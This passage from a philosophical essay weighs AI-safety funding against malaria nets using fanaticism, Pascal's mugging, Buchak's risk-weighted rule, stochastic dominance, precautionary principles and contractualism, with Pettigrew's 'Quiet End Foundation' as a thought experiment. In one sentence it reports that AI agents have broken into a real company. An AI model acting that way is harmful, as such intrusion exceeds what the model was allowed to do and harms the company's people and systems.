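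Fanaticism has awkward consequences of its own. A fanatic values a St Petersburg gamble above any prize it could yield, so whatever she won, she would want to give it back and play again. Beckstead and Thomas also show that a fanatic will prefer any chance of an infinite good to the certainty of any finite good, because she already prefers a tiny chance of some huge finite number of happy years to a hundred years for sure, and the same chance of infinitely many years would be better still. They imagine descendants who could build a superb but finite utopia, but who instead devote nearly all their resources to research into creating infinite value. These descendants are almost certain that this is impossible, but they never stop because they never become completely certain.

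One argument suggests that we should behave like fanatics even if fanaticism is probably false. Suppose you are 99.9% sure that value has a ceiling and give the remaining 0.1% to a theory on which it has none. If you treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty and maximise an average of the two theories, the average has no ceiling either, so the mugger only has to raise his offer again. Beckstead and Thomas note that you can avoid this by acting on the theory you find most likely, or by rejecting this way of handling moral uncertainty. I would prefer either to letting a 0.1% doubt decide everything, because averaging lets the theory that assigns the largest values determine the choice, just as maximising expected value lets the mugger win by promising more.

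### If fanaticism is correct

For a convinced fanatic, the comparison with Pascal's mugging isn't an objection. On her view, if averting extinction is valuable enough, she should take a one in 10 billion chance of doing it, and she doesn't need to appeal to the lives of people alive today or the neglectedness of the field. This position is coherent, and the arguments for it are better than its reputation suggests. People who dismiss it should explain which of the devil's trades they would refuse.

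Fanaticism alone doesn't settle which cause comes first, though. It implies that some number of lives would be enough at odds of one in 10 billion, but that number could be more than 10¹⁶. Ranking causes also requires a rule for weighing the number of lives against the odds, such as expected value, and an estimate of what the money achieves. If the work is as likely to cause a catastrophe as to avert one, a fanatic has no more reason to fund it than anyone else.

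She may also have to drop AI safety for positronium research, which has a far lower chance of success but an infinite payoff, so it could beat any programme whose benefits are finite. Beckstead and Thomas argue that flourishing descendants would be in the best position to find infinite value if it exists, so protecting humanity's survival may be the best way to pursue that too. The priority would then stay much the same, but for an odd reason. By the same reasoning, the main point of giving up smoking would be to live until someone discovers how to give you infinite happiness, and avoiding lung cancer would be a minor benefit.

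Expected value might not rank the fanatic's options at all. Wilkinson, who defends fanaticism, raises this problem in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* for views that add up value without a ceiling and are neutral about risk. Some probability distributions have such heavy tails, in both the good and the bad direction, that they have no average, and he argues that our evidence about humanity's future plausibly supports one of them. Expected value alone would then never rank one real option above another, so the fanatic couldn't use it to choose between funding AI safety, buying malaria nets and keeping her wallet. She would need some further rule for comparing gambles.

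## Risk aversion and stochastic dominance

A donor who distrusts expected value can give more weight to bad outcomes without capping value or ignoring small probabilities. Alternatively, she can reject only options that are worse than another on every sensible attitude to risk, and treat the rest as permissible. Whether the first approach favours work on existential risk depends mostly on which outcomes she counts as bad.

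### Buchak's rule

Sheila is a birdwatcher who enjoys each new species as much as the last. At one nature reserve she will certainly see 49 new species. At another she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and will otherwise see none. The second trip has the higher expected number of new species, at 50. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) says she can still rationally choose the first.

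The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility allows this choice. Suppose an option has a worse outcome worth *u*₁ and a better one worth *u*₂, and the better one has probability *p*. Its value is

*u*₁ + *r*(*p*) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁)

The function *r* represents the person's attitude to risk. It rises continuously from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected value. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the person is cautious, because she counts on the worse outcome and gives the possible improvement less weight than its probability. With more than two outcomes, she starts from the worst and adds each step up, multiplied by *r* of the probability of getting at least that far. (Someone who looked only at the worst outcome would be following maximin.)

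With *r*(*p*) = *p*², Sheila values the second trip at ¼ × 100 = 25 species and chooses the first.

Suppose a donor has a one-in-a-million chance of saving 8.2 billion people and will otherwise save nobody. She squares that probability to get one in a trillion, so she values the gamble at 0.0082 lives instead of the expected 8,200, and would rather save one person for certain. If the chance were a thousand times lower, its value to her would fall a millionfold.

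This means the mugger has to promise more, but he can still succeed. Pascal's probability of 10⁻¹⁶ gets a weight of 10⁻³², so the mugger has to promise more than 10³² happy days instead of 10¹⁶. If value has no ceiling, some promise is always large enough, because *r* is above zero whenever the probability is.

### Extinction as the bad outcome

The donor in this example ranked outcomes by what she would achieve. If she ranks them by how the world turns out, the same rule gives nearly the opposite result.

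Suppose the baseline risk of extinction is 10%, and her career would raise the chance of survival from 90% to 90.0001%. Survival is the better outcome, so its weight rises from 0.9² = 0.81 to 0.900001² = 0.8100018. That is an increase of 1.8 in a million, compared with 1 in a million for an expected-value maximiser. Saving a child from malaria adds one life whether or not humanity survives, so it still counts as one life. Aversion to bad outcomes therefore makes preventing extinction 1.8 times as important relative to malaria nets.

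With this *r*, the multiplier is twice the probability of survival, so it is below one if survival is less likely than not. But for anyone who thinks humanity will probably survive, risk aversion strengthens the case for existential-risk work, provided that extinction is the worst possible outcome.

### When survival could be worse

Pettigrew first denies that extinction is the worst outcome. He imagines four futures and measures their value in years of extraordinarily happy life. In the best, ten billion people live such lives for a billion years, while in the worst, ten billion people suffer for just as long, perhaps enslaved by a small oligarchy. The last column shows how much weight each future gets from someone with *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.5, who is less cautious than the people in the examples above.

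| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00000003 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99% | 0.985 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 | 0.015 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 0.00000015 |

The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, but a cautious person gives the miserable one nearly five times as much weight. They therefore value humanity's prospects at about −10¹², which is worse than extinction.

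Pettigrew then compares two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 and raises the chances of the other three futures in proportion. In expected value, this is worth about a billion years of happy life. With the weights above, it is as bad as losing about nine million years. The Quiet End Foundation works for a painless end to humanity and has the opposite effect on the probabilities, so the cautious person should give to it instead.

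Pettigrew suggests that even people who don't mind risk may have to agree. He imagines eight climbers roped together below a dangerous stretch. Five would accept the risk of injury for a chance at the summit, but three would rather go down, and the leader has no time to ask them. He thinks she should turn back, because the more cautious members' preferences deserve extra weight when a choice could seriously harm them. If most people are cautious, and the choice between the charities affects everyone, a donor should perhaps choose cautiously on their behalf.

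He isn't telling anyone to hasten extinction. He says he doesn't know what overall conclusion to draw and expects many readers to see the result as a reason to reject one of the premises.

The easiest premise for a longtermist to reject is the one-in-100,000 chance of a long happy future. Buchak's rule shrinks small chances of very good outcomes, so the result depends heavily on this number. If the happy future stays a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, the cautious person above prefers the Happy Future Fund once the happy future's probability exceeds about one in 10,000. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the probability has to exceed about one in 100. Pettigrew's result holds under different assumptions about the risk of extinction and how far a donation shifts it, but a longtermist who gives a flourishing future a 10% chance can be fairly risk-averse and still want to prevent extinction.

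She could also question whether extreme misery is as bad as extreme happiness is good. A happy future might contain art and science that have value beyond the pleasure they give, while a miserable one might contain nothing that is bad beyond the suffering it causes. For *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.5, this is enough to favor the Happy Future Fund if it makes the happy future about 2.5 times as valuable. For *p*^1.6, even making it eight times as valuable isn't enough. Counting animals could weaken the case for the Fund, since there are now many more livestock than there used to be, and they live in much worse conditions.

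Another answer is to spend the money on making the future better as well as longer. Pettigrew replies that the Quiet End Foundation could also improve whatever future occurs if humanity survives. When both charities do this, a small improvement is enough for the Happy Future Fund to win under *p*^1.5. Under *p*², it loses even if the money makes the happy future 18 times as likely relative to the miserable one.

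One can also reject risk aversion in moral choices. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that each decision belongs to a longer series, and that all but the most risk-averse people would want us to maximise expected value throughout the series. This is a good reason for a hospital to ignore the risk in any one of thousands of treatments. The argument is much weaker for existential risk, because humanity has only one future, and even someone who takes 10,000 independent bets at one in a million has only about a 1% chance of winning at least one.

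Aversion to bad outcomes therefore doesn't settle whether to prevent extinction, because it gives more weight to whatever one thinks the worst realistic future is. People who think that future is lasting tyranny have a reason to work on preventing it instead.

### Aversion to making no difference

Many donors call themselves risk-averse when they mean that they don't want to spend their money and achieve nothing. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes Evie, who has $1,000 and believes that giving it to prevent extinction has higher expected value than giving it to a global health charity. But her money has perhaps one chance in a trillion trillion of preventing extinction, so she is considering the charity.

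To justify this, Evie has to be averse to risk in the difference she herself makes. Aversion to bad outcomes in general wouldn't justify it, since extinction may be the worst of them. With the first kind of aversion, *r*(*p*) = *p*² gives her one in 10²⁴ chance a weight of one in 10⁴⁸, and the health charity is by far the better choice.

Greaves and colleagues argue that this kind of aversion conflicts with simply wanting the world to be better. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and how good the world is depends on the result and on what the donor does.

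| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 25 |

Option A makes a difference of 10 on either heads or tails. Option B makes no difference on heads and a difference of 25 on tails. A donor with *r*(*p*) = *p*² values B at ¼ × 25 = 6.25, so she chooses A. But A leaves the world at 20 or 10, and B leaves it at 25 or 10, with equal probability in each case. Someone who cared only about how good the world is would choose B.

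The problem gets worse when several people act. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project, which saves two people but does harm equivalent to half a death, and a risky one, which saves either four people or nobody with equal probability. If both men choose the risky project, exactly one of them will succeed. Each man values his own risky project at ¼ × 4 = 1, less than the 1.5 he gets from the safe one. So both choose the safe project and together do three lives' worth of good, although they would certainly have saved four people if both had taken the risk.

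Kosonen's asteroid interceptors are a similar case. They are almost certain to work if launched together, but a donor who is strongly averse to achieving nothing won't pay for any single one.

Greaves and colleagues argue that wanting to make a difference isn't pure benevolence and can lead to strange wishes. A rescuer who wanted above all to make a big difference would hope for a landslide in which he saves six people and 14 die, rather than one in which he saves two and one dies. They don't claim that the desire is wrong, and it might make a person's life more meaningful, for example. Evie is free to prefer the health charity, but if she is trying to do the most good, her dislike of failure isn't a good reason to choose it.

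### Rethink Priorities' comparison

In *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (Rethink Priorities, 2023), Laura Duffy estimated how much these attitudes matter in practice. She simulated the good done by $1,000 given to work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk, then ranked the results under several kinds of risk aversion.

She included two types of existential-risk project. "Risky" projects have a higher expected value than "conservative" ones, but are less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. For each type, the benefit of averting a catastrophe lasts either 100 to 1,000 years or 10,000 to 100,000 years.

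The table gives scores in powers of ten. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of good per $1,000, and −3 means more than 1,000 units of harm. The units differ between columns, so scores are comparable only within a column. The second and third columns assume moderate aversion, and the last assumes strong aversion to relying on uncertain probabilities.

| Project | Expected value | Averse to bad outcomes | Averse to making no difference | Averse to uncertain probabilities |
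|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk, risky, longer benefit | 5 | 4 | −5 | −5 |
| Existential risk, conservative, longer benefit | 4 | 3 | −3 | 4 |
| Existential risk, risky, shorter benefit | 3 | 2 | −3 | −3 |
| Existential risk, conservative, shorter benefit | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Campaigns against cages for hens | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(Duffy revised the analysis in November 2023, but these scores stayed the same apart from rounding.)

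People who maximise expected value or are averse to bad outcomes should fund existential-risk work with long-lasting benefits. Those who are averse to making no difference should fund none of the four projects, because they give so much weight to the chance of achieving nothing or causing a catastrophe. Even slight aversion of this kind is enough. An expected-value maximiser would give up saving ten people for certain if the chance of saving 1,000 instead were above 1%. Someone who needs a 3% chance is already too averse to fund any of the existential-risk projects, and someone with *r*(*p*) = *p*² would need 10%.

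The last column separates the projects by how likely they are to backfire. A donor who distrusts rough probabilities can still fund conservative work on existential risk, such as protecting an AI system from theft, if she is confident that it helps more than it harms.

Malaria nets don't come first in any column. Campaigns against caging hens beat them by at least a factor of ten under nearly every attitude to risk Duffy tried. This result depends on her assumption that hens are probably sentient and, if so, have on average about 29% of a human's capacity for welfare. At 1% to 4%, Duffy thinks the campaigns would probably still do more good than nets, but by less than a factor of ten. Someone who gives animals' suffering no weight would put nets first in the third column.

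Duffy's results in the second column seem to contradict Pettigrew's because the two consider different bad outcomes. Duffy's list includes suffering hens, suffering shrimp and the loss of humanity's future. It omits the outcome that produces Pettigrew's result, a long and miserable future, though Rethink Priorities suggests adding future suffering in later work. Many of the other inputs are guesses, so the table is better evidence of how attitudes to risk change a ranking than of which charity is best.

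### Rejecting only dominated options

Some of these attitudes to risk are controversial, but almost all decision theorists agree that we shouldn't choose an option if another stochastically dominates it. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. Buchak's rule respects this requirement. Tarsney (2019) proposes in *Exceeding Expectations* that it is the only requirement, so any option is permissible unless another dominates it.

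Ruling out only stochastically dominated options looks far too permissive. A 50% chance of saving 1,000 people doesn't dominate a 51% chance of saving ten, because the second is slightly more likely to save at least one person. Tarsney answers that we should compare the total value of the world under each option, and that we are very uncertain how much value the world contains apart from the effects of our choice. This background uncertainty lets some options dominate others that they wouldn't dominate without it.

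Suppose you can do nothing or take a gamble that is equally likely to save two people or kill one. Suppose also that you are 95% sure the value of everything else is within 500 lives of your best guess. Each one-life interval near the middle of the probability curve Tarsney uses then has a probability of about 0.3%.

For any benchmark near the middle, the gamble lifts the world to that benchmark if everything else falls short by up to two lives and you win, which has a probability of ½ × 2 × 0.3% = 0.3%. It drops the world below the benchmark if everything else exceeds it by less than one life and you lose, which has a probability of ½ × 0.3% = 0.15%. Taking the gamble therefore makes the world more likely to reach the benchmark. The probabilities are smaller for benchmarks further out, but they change so little from one life to the next that the gamble still makes reaching the benchmark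 more likely. Since this holds for every benchmark, the gamble stochastically dominates doing nothing.

Tarsney then varies the chance of winning while keeping the chance of killing someone at 50%. The gamble has the higher expected value if the chance of winning is above 25%, and it dominates if the chance is above about 25.2%. In this range, someone who rejects only dominated options must behave almost exactly like an expected-value maximiser.

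If the prize is 2,000 lives, expected value favours the gamble once the chance of winning exceeds 0.025%, but the gamble doesn't dominate until the chance is about 0.3%. Consider a benchmark that the world would otherwise reach half the time. The possible death lowers the chance of reaching it by about 0.15 percentage points. Winning helps only if the world would otherwise have fallen short, so even an infinite prize can't raise the chance by more than half the probability of winning. Between 0.025% and 0.3%, you may take the gamble or refuse it, and a mugger can't change that by promising more.

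### What this implies for existential risk

Suppose the alternative to a long shot is a sure benefit, and the long shot's prize is enormous. The long shot then dominates only if its probability is greater than roughly

sure benefit given up ÷ width of the background uncertainty

where the width is the size of the range that contains the middle half of the probability. Tarsney thinks a width of a billion lives is conservative. With that width, a donor who could save one life for certain may decline any gamble with odds below about one in a billion. Above those odds, she has to take the gamble if the prize is astronomical.

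The table rearranges this to show how wide the background uncertainty must be before each long shot becomes compulsory. The figures are accurate only to about a factor of ten. They assume that nets save a life for $5,000 and that each prize is much larger than the width of that uncertainty.

| Long shot | Sure benefit given up | Probability | Width needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion for AI safety (Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound) | 200,000 lives | 1 in 100,000 | 20 billion lives |
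| The same, a thousand times less effective | 200,000 lives | 1 in 100 million | 20 trillion lives |
| Bostrom's mugger, asking for $5,000 | 1 life | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10 quadrillion lives |
| Bostrom's mugger, asking for a wallet worth one happy day | 1/20,000 of a life | 10⁻¹⁶ | 500 billion lives |

A width of 20 billion lives isn't hard to reach. About 100 billion people have already lived, and someone who can't tell whether their lives were on average half as good as a good life or 80% as good is uncertain by the equivalent of 30 billion good lives. The size of the donation doesn't matter, because a $10,000 gift has a hundred-thousandth of the effect and gives up a hundred-thousandth of the benefit. A lone donor who cares about the total value in the world may therefore be required to choose AI safety over nets, even if she doesn't accept that she should always maximise expected value.

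She does have to count future people. If only the living matter, AI safety has a lower expected value than bed nets on Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, and an option can't stochastically dominate one with a higher expected value.

The harder problem is that the width may be too great. The universe has no known upper limit on its size, and Tarsney argues that we should be vastly uncertain about how much value it contains. Once the width exceeds 500 billion lives, Pascal must hand over his wallet if the promise is large enough, although he might still refuse to pay $5,000 because he would have more to lose.

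Tarsney accepts this kind of result. He thinks the case against dominated options is much stronger than our intuitions about tiny probabilities, so if a gamble that seems Pascalian turns out to dominate, we should take it. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, he judged that our uncertainty is probably great enough to require work on existential risk when it has the higher expected value, even at the pessimistic odds of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ per $1 million, though he called the case borderline. But those odds require a width of roughly ten quadrillion lives, which is far more than is needed for dominance to require Pascal to hand over his wallet.

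Background uncertainty also offers a reply to Pettigrew. Because Buchak's rule respects dominance, it can't favour the Quiet End Foundation if the Happy Future Fund dominates it. In Pettigrew's model, this happens when the width of the background uncertainty is about 6 × 10¹⁸ years of happy life, somewhat less than the value of one long happy future. So a cautious person who ranks whole worlds and is that uncertain about the rest of the universe should choose the Happy Future Fund.

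All of this assumes that the background uncertainty is independent of what the donor's choice achieves, which is doubtful. We don't know whether minds running on computers have experiences, and the answer affects both the value of distant civilisations and the value of our own descendants. The universe may also be infinite, in which case there is no agreed way to compare its total value under different choices. Tarsney leaves that problem open, and notes that it is at least as serious for expected value reasoning.

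## Precaution, duties and the value of humanity's survival

All the decision rules covered so far need some estimate of how likely an effort is to succeed. Many people who prioritize existential risk never make one. They think that nobody may gamble with everyone's life, or that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake, whatever the odds. If they are right, the charge of Pascal's mugging doesn't apply to them, because they aren't multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous value.

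### Preparing for the worst case

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It ignores probabilities, so nobody should follow it all the time. If the worst that could happen at home were a dull afternoon, someone following maximin would skip every wedding that required a drive, because they could die in a crash.

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate change, therefore restricts the rule. In a 2006 paper that Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, call seminal, he borrows from John Rawls's theory of justice and allows maximin only under these conditions:

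- We have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- We care little about what we might gain beyond the minimum that the safest option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that we can't accept.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly argues in *Laws of Fear* that maximin is appealing when outcomes could be extremely bad and scientists can't say how likely they are. He gives global warming as a possible example.

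The condition that probabilities can't be estimated reliably fits AI fairly well. Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from a fraction of one per cent to more than 10%, and nobody has validated a method for producing them. But someone who defends priority for existential risk on this ground can't also answer the Pascal's mugging objection by saying that 10% is an ordinary probability.

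How much we would lose through precaution depends on the policy. The United States could easily afford the $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley want it to spend on AI safety. But it might lose a great deal by giving up advanced AI for ten years, since Jones calculated that people would accept a 25% risk of extinction in return for AI that halved death rates. Sunstein's article *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which mentions AI, warns that removing the worst case can be costly or dangerous in itself, can eliminate large benefits or "miracles", and can create new risks of unknown size, all of which could apply to a ten-year halt.

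Extinction is unacceptable, but spending on AI safety doesn't rule it out. The table shows what happens when a donor uses maximin to decide how to spend $1 billion.

| $1 billion spent on | If AI goes well | If AI kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | Humanity survives, with 200,000 more children | Extinction, but 200,000 children lived a little longer |
| AI safety | Humanity survives | Extinction |

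On Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound, the AI safety money makes the last column less likely by one in 100,000. This reduction makes no difference under maximin, which ranks options by how bad their worst outcomes are, regardless of probability. The worst outcome is slightly less bad if the donor buys nets, so maximin favours nets. It would favour them even if the AI safety work cut the risk from 10% to 0.001%.

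Maximin can support a measure against AI only if the measure makes the catastrophe impossible. A perfectly enforced worldwide ban might do that, but an engineered germ could still kill everyone, so the worst outcome would still be extinction. We could consider only catastrophes that AI causes, but then we couldn't use maximin to compare AI with other causes of catastrophe.

Under a milder pessimism, lowering a risk does count as a benefit. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes a justification based on aversion to ambiguity, on which people who can't assign sharp probabilities should decide as if the unfavourable ones were correct. (Its other justification is the aversion to risk that Buchak's rule expresses.) This might strengthen the case for AI safety work if we were unsure only about the baseline risk, but we are also unsure whether the work helps. In the earlier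 example of imprecise probabilities, the unfavourable end of the range had the project causing more deaths than it prevented, so a pessimist would buy nets.

Sunstein's own principle for catastrophes is not really an alternative to expected value. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) bases it partly on the distinction between known and unknown probabilities, but also on people's failure to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses. Sunstein adds that politicians may delay too long when the costs of precautions come now and the benefits come much later. The last two points are reasons to correct a government that spends less than expected value justifies.

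*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) suggests that regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later. With AI, this could mean a system for checking who is training large models, so that governments could stop them if the evidence of danger grew stronger. This seems attractive because it would probably cost far less than a ban. But the value of an option depends partly on how likely we are to use it, so a government deciding how much to pay still has to estimate the risk.

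### Realistic catastrophes

Under the simplest precautionary principle, we should take precautions against any activity that might cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the catastrophe is. In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson objected that this reasoning has the same form as Pascal's wager and the same flaw. For all we know, God rewards people who believe only what the evidence supports and punishes those who believe in order to be safe. Similarly, any precaution might lead to a catastrophe of its own. Suppose governments halt AI development because AI might kill everyone. The halt might also prevent the development of a vaccine that would have stopped a plague from killing everyone, so the principle both requires the halt and forbids it.

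Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, makes the same complaint about strong versions of the principle, calling them "literally paralyzing" because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk.

The usual reply is to count only catastrophes that could realistically happen. According to the philosopher Hopster, this requirement has several names. Gardiner restricts precaution to "realistic outcomes", Henry Shue has an "anti-paranoia requirement", and Carter and Peterson ignore risks too small to warrant legal attention. Under this requirement, Pascal can refuse Bostrom's mugger, because the mugger's claim to come from the Seventh Dimension isn't a realistic possibility.

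It is harder to say what makes a possibility realistic. If the test is a minimum probability, it has the same problems as Buffon's and Monton's thresholds, such as depending on how finely we divide the outcomes. Requiring a minimum probability where we have no reliable probabilities also seems odd, but it isn't contradictory. We can be sure that a stranger is over 18 without having any idea whether he is 40 or 60, and we might be sure that the risk from AI is above one in a million without being able to say much more.

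Shue's standard requires that we understand the mechanism of the catastrophe and can see the conditions for it building up. AI partly meets this standard. AI agents have broken into a real company, and AI systems are becoming more capable, but experts still disagree about whether the later steps towards extinction would work.

However, Balfour's mugger meets Shue's standard at least as well. He warned of a plague, and we know how plagues kill people. The unrealistic part of his story was that buying a pint would stop it. The stranger who offers to fix God's coin also describes a realistic danger, with a probability of 50%, but an unrealistic remedy. The requirement therefore has to cover the remedy as well as the danger. A government programme on AI safety should pass, because it is realistic to expect $10 billion to reduce the risk. Whether a single donation passes depends on whether we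 judge it alone or as part of the whole effort.

Even after we exclude unrealistic stories, genuine risks remain on both sides, and we still need a way to weigh them. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) proves results for two plausible versions of the principle, which show that precaution is hard to combine with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

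Suppose a rule allows us to accept an extra one-in-a-million risk of extinction in return for a large enough ordinary benefit. If we do this 100,000 times, the total risk is about 9.5%. A rule that never allows it would avoid this result, but it would also require us to give up any number of malaria nets for any realistic cut in the risk of extinction, even if the cut were a thousand times smaller. This second rule ranks AI safety work above malaria prevention only by ignoring how much the work achieves, much as the mugger's victim does.

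Precaution may not be a single rule. *There is no core to precaution* argues that a handful of practices from navigation match our intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* also describes versions that are procedures, such as reversing the burden of proof, which would require an AI company to show that a model was safe before releasing it.

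This is a sensible demand to make of companies, and critics don't have to estimate the risk before making it. But someone still has to decide how safe is safe enough, because any safety argument might be flawed. And while a burden of proof helps regulators decide what to ask of a company, it doesn't help a donor choose between funding AI safety and malaria nets.

### Comparing complaints one at a time

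Another approach is to consider what we could justify to each person our choices affect. Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only because of what it does to them, and we may not add their complaints together. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran gives the example of choosing between saving one person from death and saving a hundred people from a headache. A contractualist compares the dying person's complaint with each headache sufferer's separately, so she would save the dying person even if a billion people had headaches.

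The 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's calculation therefore no longer count as a reason to prevent extinction. *What's wrong with human extinction?* (Finneron-Burns, 2017) considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end civilisation, cause living people pain or death, and traumatise them. Finneron-Burns argues that a contractualist can count only the pain, the deaths and the trauma. If everyone happily chose not to have children, a contractualist would apparently have no objection. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) challenges the assumption that merely possible people have no claim to be born.

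Extinction through AI would kill everyone alive, so it doesn't matter much here whether people not yet born can have complaints. Curran (2025) assumes in *Longtermism and aggregation* that they can but argues that their complaints would still be too weak.

In her example, a philanthropist called Arthur can pay to treat ten patients who will otherwise die, or he can fund research on AI security. The research would lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills all 100 million people in a country from one in a million to one in two million. In expectation, it would save 50 people, five times as many as the treatment. But each of the 100 million has only a one in two million chance of being saved by it, while each patient is almost certain to be cured. Arthur should therefore treat the patients.

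Contractualists sometimes judge a policy by how people end up instead of by their prospects beforehand. Imagine that each of the 100 million people faces a separate risk of death. About 100 would die without the research and 50 with it, so Arthur could expect to save about 50 people. But the risk of an AI catastrophe is shared, so either everyone dies or nobody does. Arthur is almost certain that the research won't save anyone, so Curran still discounts each complaint to one two-millionth of its strength.

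Some philosophers think we may add complaints together when each is nearly as serious as the competing complaint. On their view, we may save ten people from quadriplegia instead of saving one from death. Curran thinks tiny risks of death aren't serious enough to be added together. She imagines Harry, who sees a child choking on the other side of a dangerous road. He would be wrong to stay where he is to avoid a very small risk of being run over. If that risk doesn't excuse him from saving the child, many people who each face an equally small risk can't demand that someone else let her die.

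Curran also denies that a high baseline risk would change this. The complaints are weak because we can do so little about the risk, however large it is. Thornley makes a similar point about God's coin.

Contractualism protects us from Yudkowsky's mugger, whose threat depends on the number of victims. Curran says judging acts by how people end up blocks Pascal's mugging, but Bostrom's mugger promises an enormous benefit to just one person. Suppose he offers a sick child 10¹⁸ happy days in return for medicine that would give another child 50 such days. If Pascal discounts the promise to 10⁻¹⁶ of its value, the first child's claim is still worth 100 happy days, twice the second's. To refuse, a contractualist needs a limit on how much one life can gain, or some other way of discounting.

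The choice between AI safety and malaria nets is also less clear-cut than Arthur's, because a net gives a child only a small chance of benefiting. If it costs $5 to protect a child and $5,000 to save a life, each protected child's risk of death falls by one in 1,000. On Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound, $1 billion of AI safety work lowers everyone's risk by one in 100,000, so the child's claim is a hundred times stronger. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* also favors malaria nets (AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation).

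This result depends on how much money we consider at once. If $100 billion lowered the risk from AI by a hundred times as much as $1 billion, each living person's claim to that spending would be as strong as the claim of a child who needs a net, except that the child has more years to lose. Spending more on nets protects more children but doesn't strengthen any one child's claim. A contractualist might therefore approve of a large government programme on AI safety and still tell an individual donor to buy nets.

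Curran uses similar reasoning to avoid an embarrassing conclusion about natural disasters. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in a city. The government can pay either for engineering work that would protect them or for an expensive treatment that would save one patient, Donald. The engineering would save 5,000 people in expectation, but contractualism seems to require treating Donald. Curran replies that a government with many such projects can reasonably expect some of them to save lives, and can justify the programme as a whole. She admits that this reasoning would also allow a government to include a useless project in a good programme.

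She doubts that the same defence applies to existential-risk work, because making success likely would take an impractical number of projects. She may be right about the distant future, which is mostly what she has in mind. But in the earlier example, 10,000 AI safety workers together have a one-in-100 chance of averting a catastrophe, which is 20 times the volcano's chance of erupting. If that estimate is right, it would be strange to protect the city from the volcano but ignore the risk from AI.

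Even so, contractualism is a poor way to argue that AI safety should come before other causes. Under contractualism, protecting people from heatwaves and floods will probably take priority over AI safety, as malaria nets do, because some damage from climate change is almost certain. Curran herself suggests that there may be no consistent moral theory that both stops a crowd's trivial complaints from outweighing one person's serious complaint and lets us prepare for catastrophes.

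### Creating a risk and failing to prevent one

Arthur has to decide whom to help, but an AI company may be creating the danger itself, and people can object to that much more strongly.

Suppose that a company's next model has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Each of the 8.2 billion people alive can complain that the company is exposing them to that risk without their consent. The risk is a thousand times the reduction each person gets from $1 billion of AI safety work, on Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound. One person's complaint is enough, so nobody has to add up the complaints or mention future generations.

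The duty can't forbid every risk, because then nobody could drive. Curran describes a new flight path that shortens many journeys but exposes the only inhabitant of a remote island to a tiny risk from falling planes. Most people would allow the flight path. So the duty needs a limit, and whether a company exceeds it depends on probabilities. The duty then passes the thousandfold test, because we would stop an airline that exposed everyone below to a 1% risk of death, but perhaps not one that exposed them to a risk of one in 100,000.

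A developer might reply that the same people stand to benefit from AI. Jones's 25% suggests that some of them would accept the risk, but a contractualist wouldn't settle the matter by considering a typical person. A healthy 20-year-old has less to gain from an early cure for cancer than a sick 70-year-old does, and more years to lose, so she could reasonably object. Being willing to accept a risk also isn't consenting to it. Even if most patients would agree to an operation, a surgeon may not perform it on someone who hasn't agreed.

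Developers also say that if they stop, a competitor will build the same thing. If so, one developer's choice makes less difference, but that isn't much of an excuse. A factory owner can't justify poisoning a river because a neighbour would have done so anyway. A developer has a better defence if its involvement makes the technology safer than it would otherwise be.

This duty does set a priority for an AI company. The company can't make up for endangering everyone by buying malaria nets for some of them, so it has to first deal with the risk it creates. Governments also have a reason to stop companies from imposing such risks on their citizens.

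A donor with no connection to AI, by contrast, doesn't expose anyone to danger by buying malaria nets. She may have a duty to help people, but children at risk of malaria have a claim to that help too. Someone whose fortune comes from shares in an AI company is in between, and might reasonably feel obliged to spend some of it on reducing the risk.

### Humanity's own value

Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that many people think extinction would be a tragedy but agree less about why. One explanation is that something precious would be lost, apart from extinction's effects on individuals.

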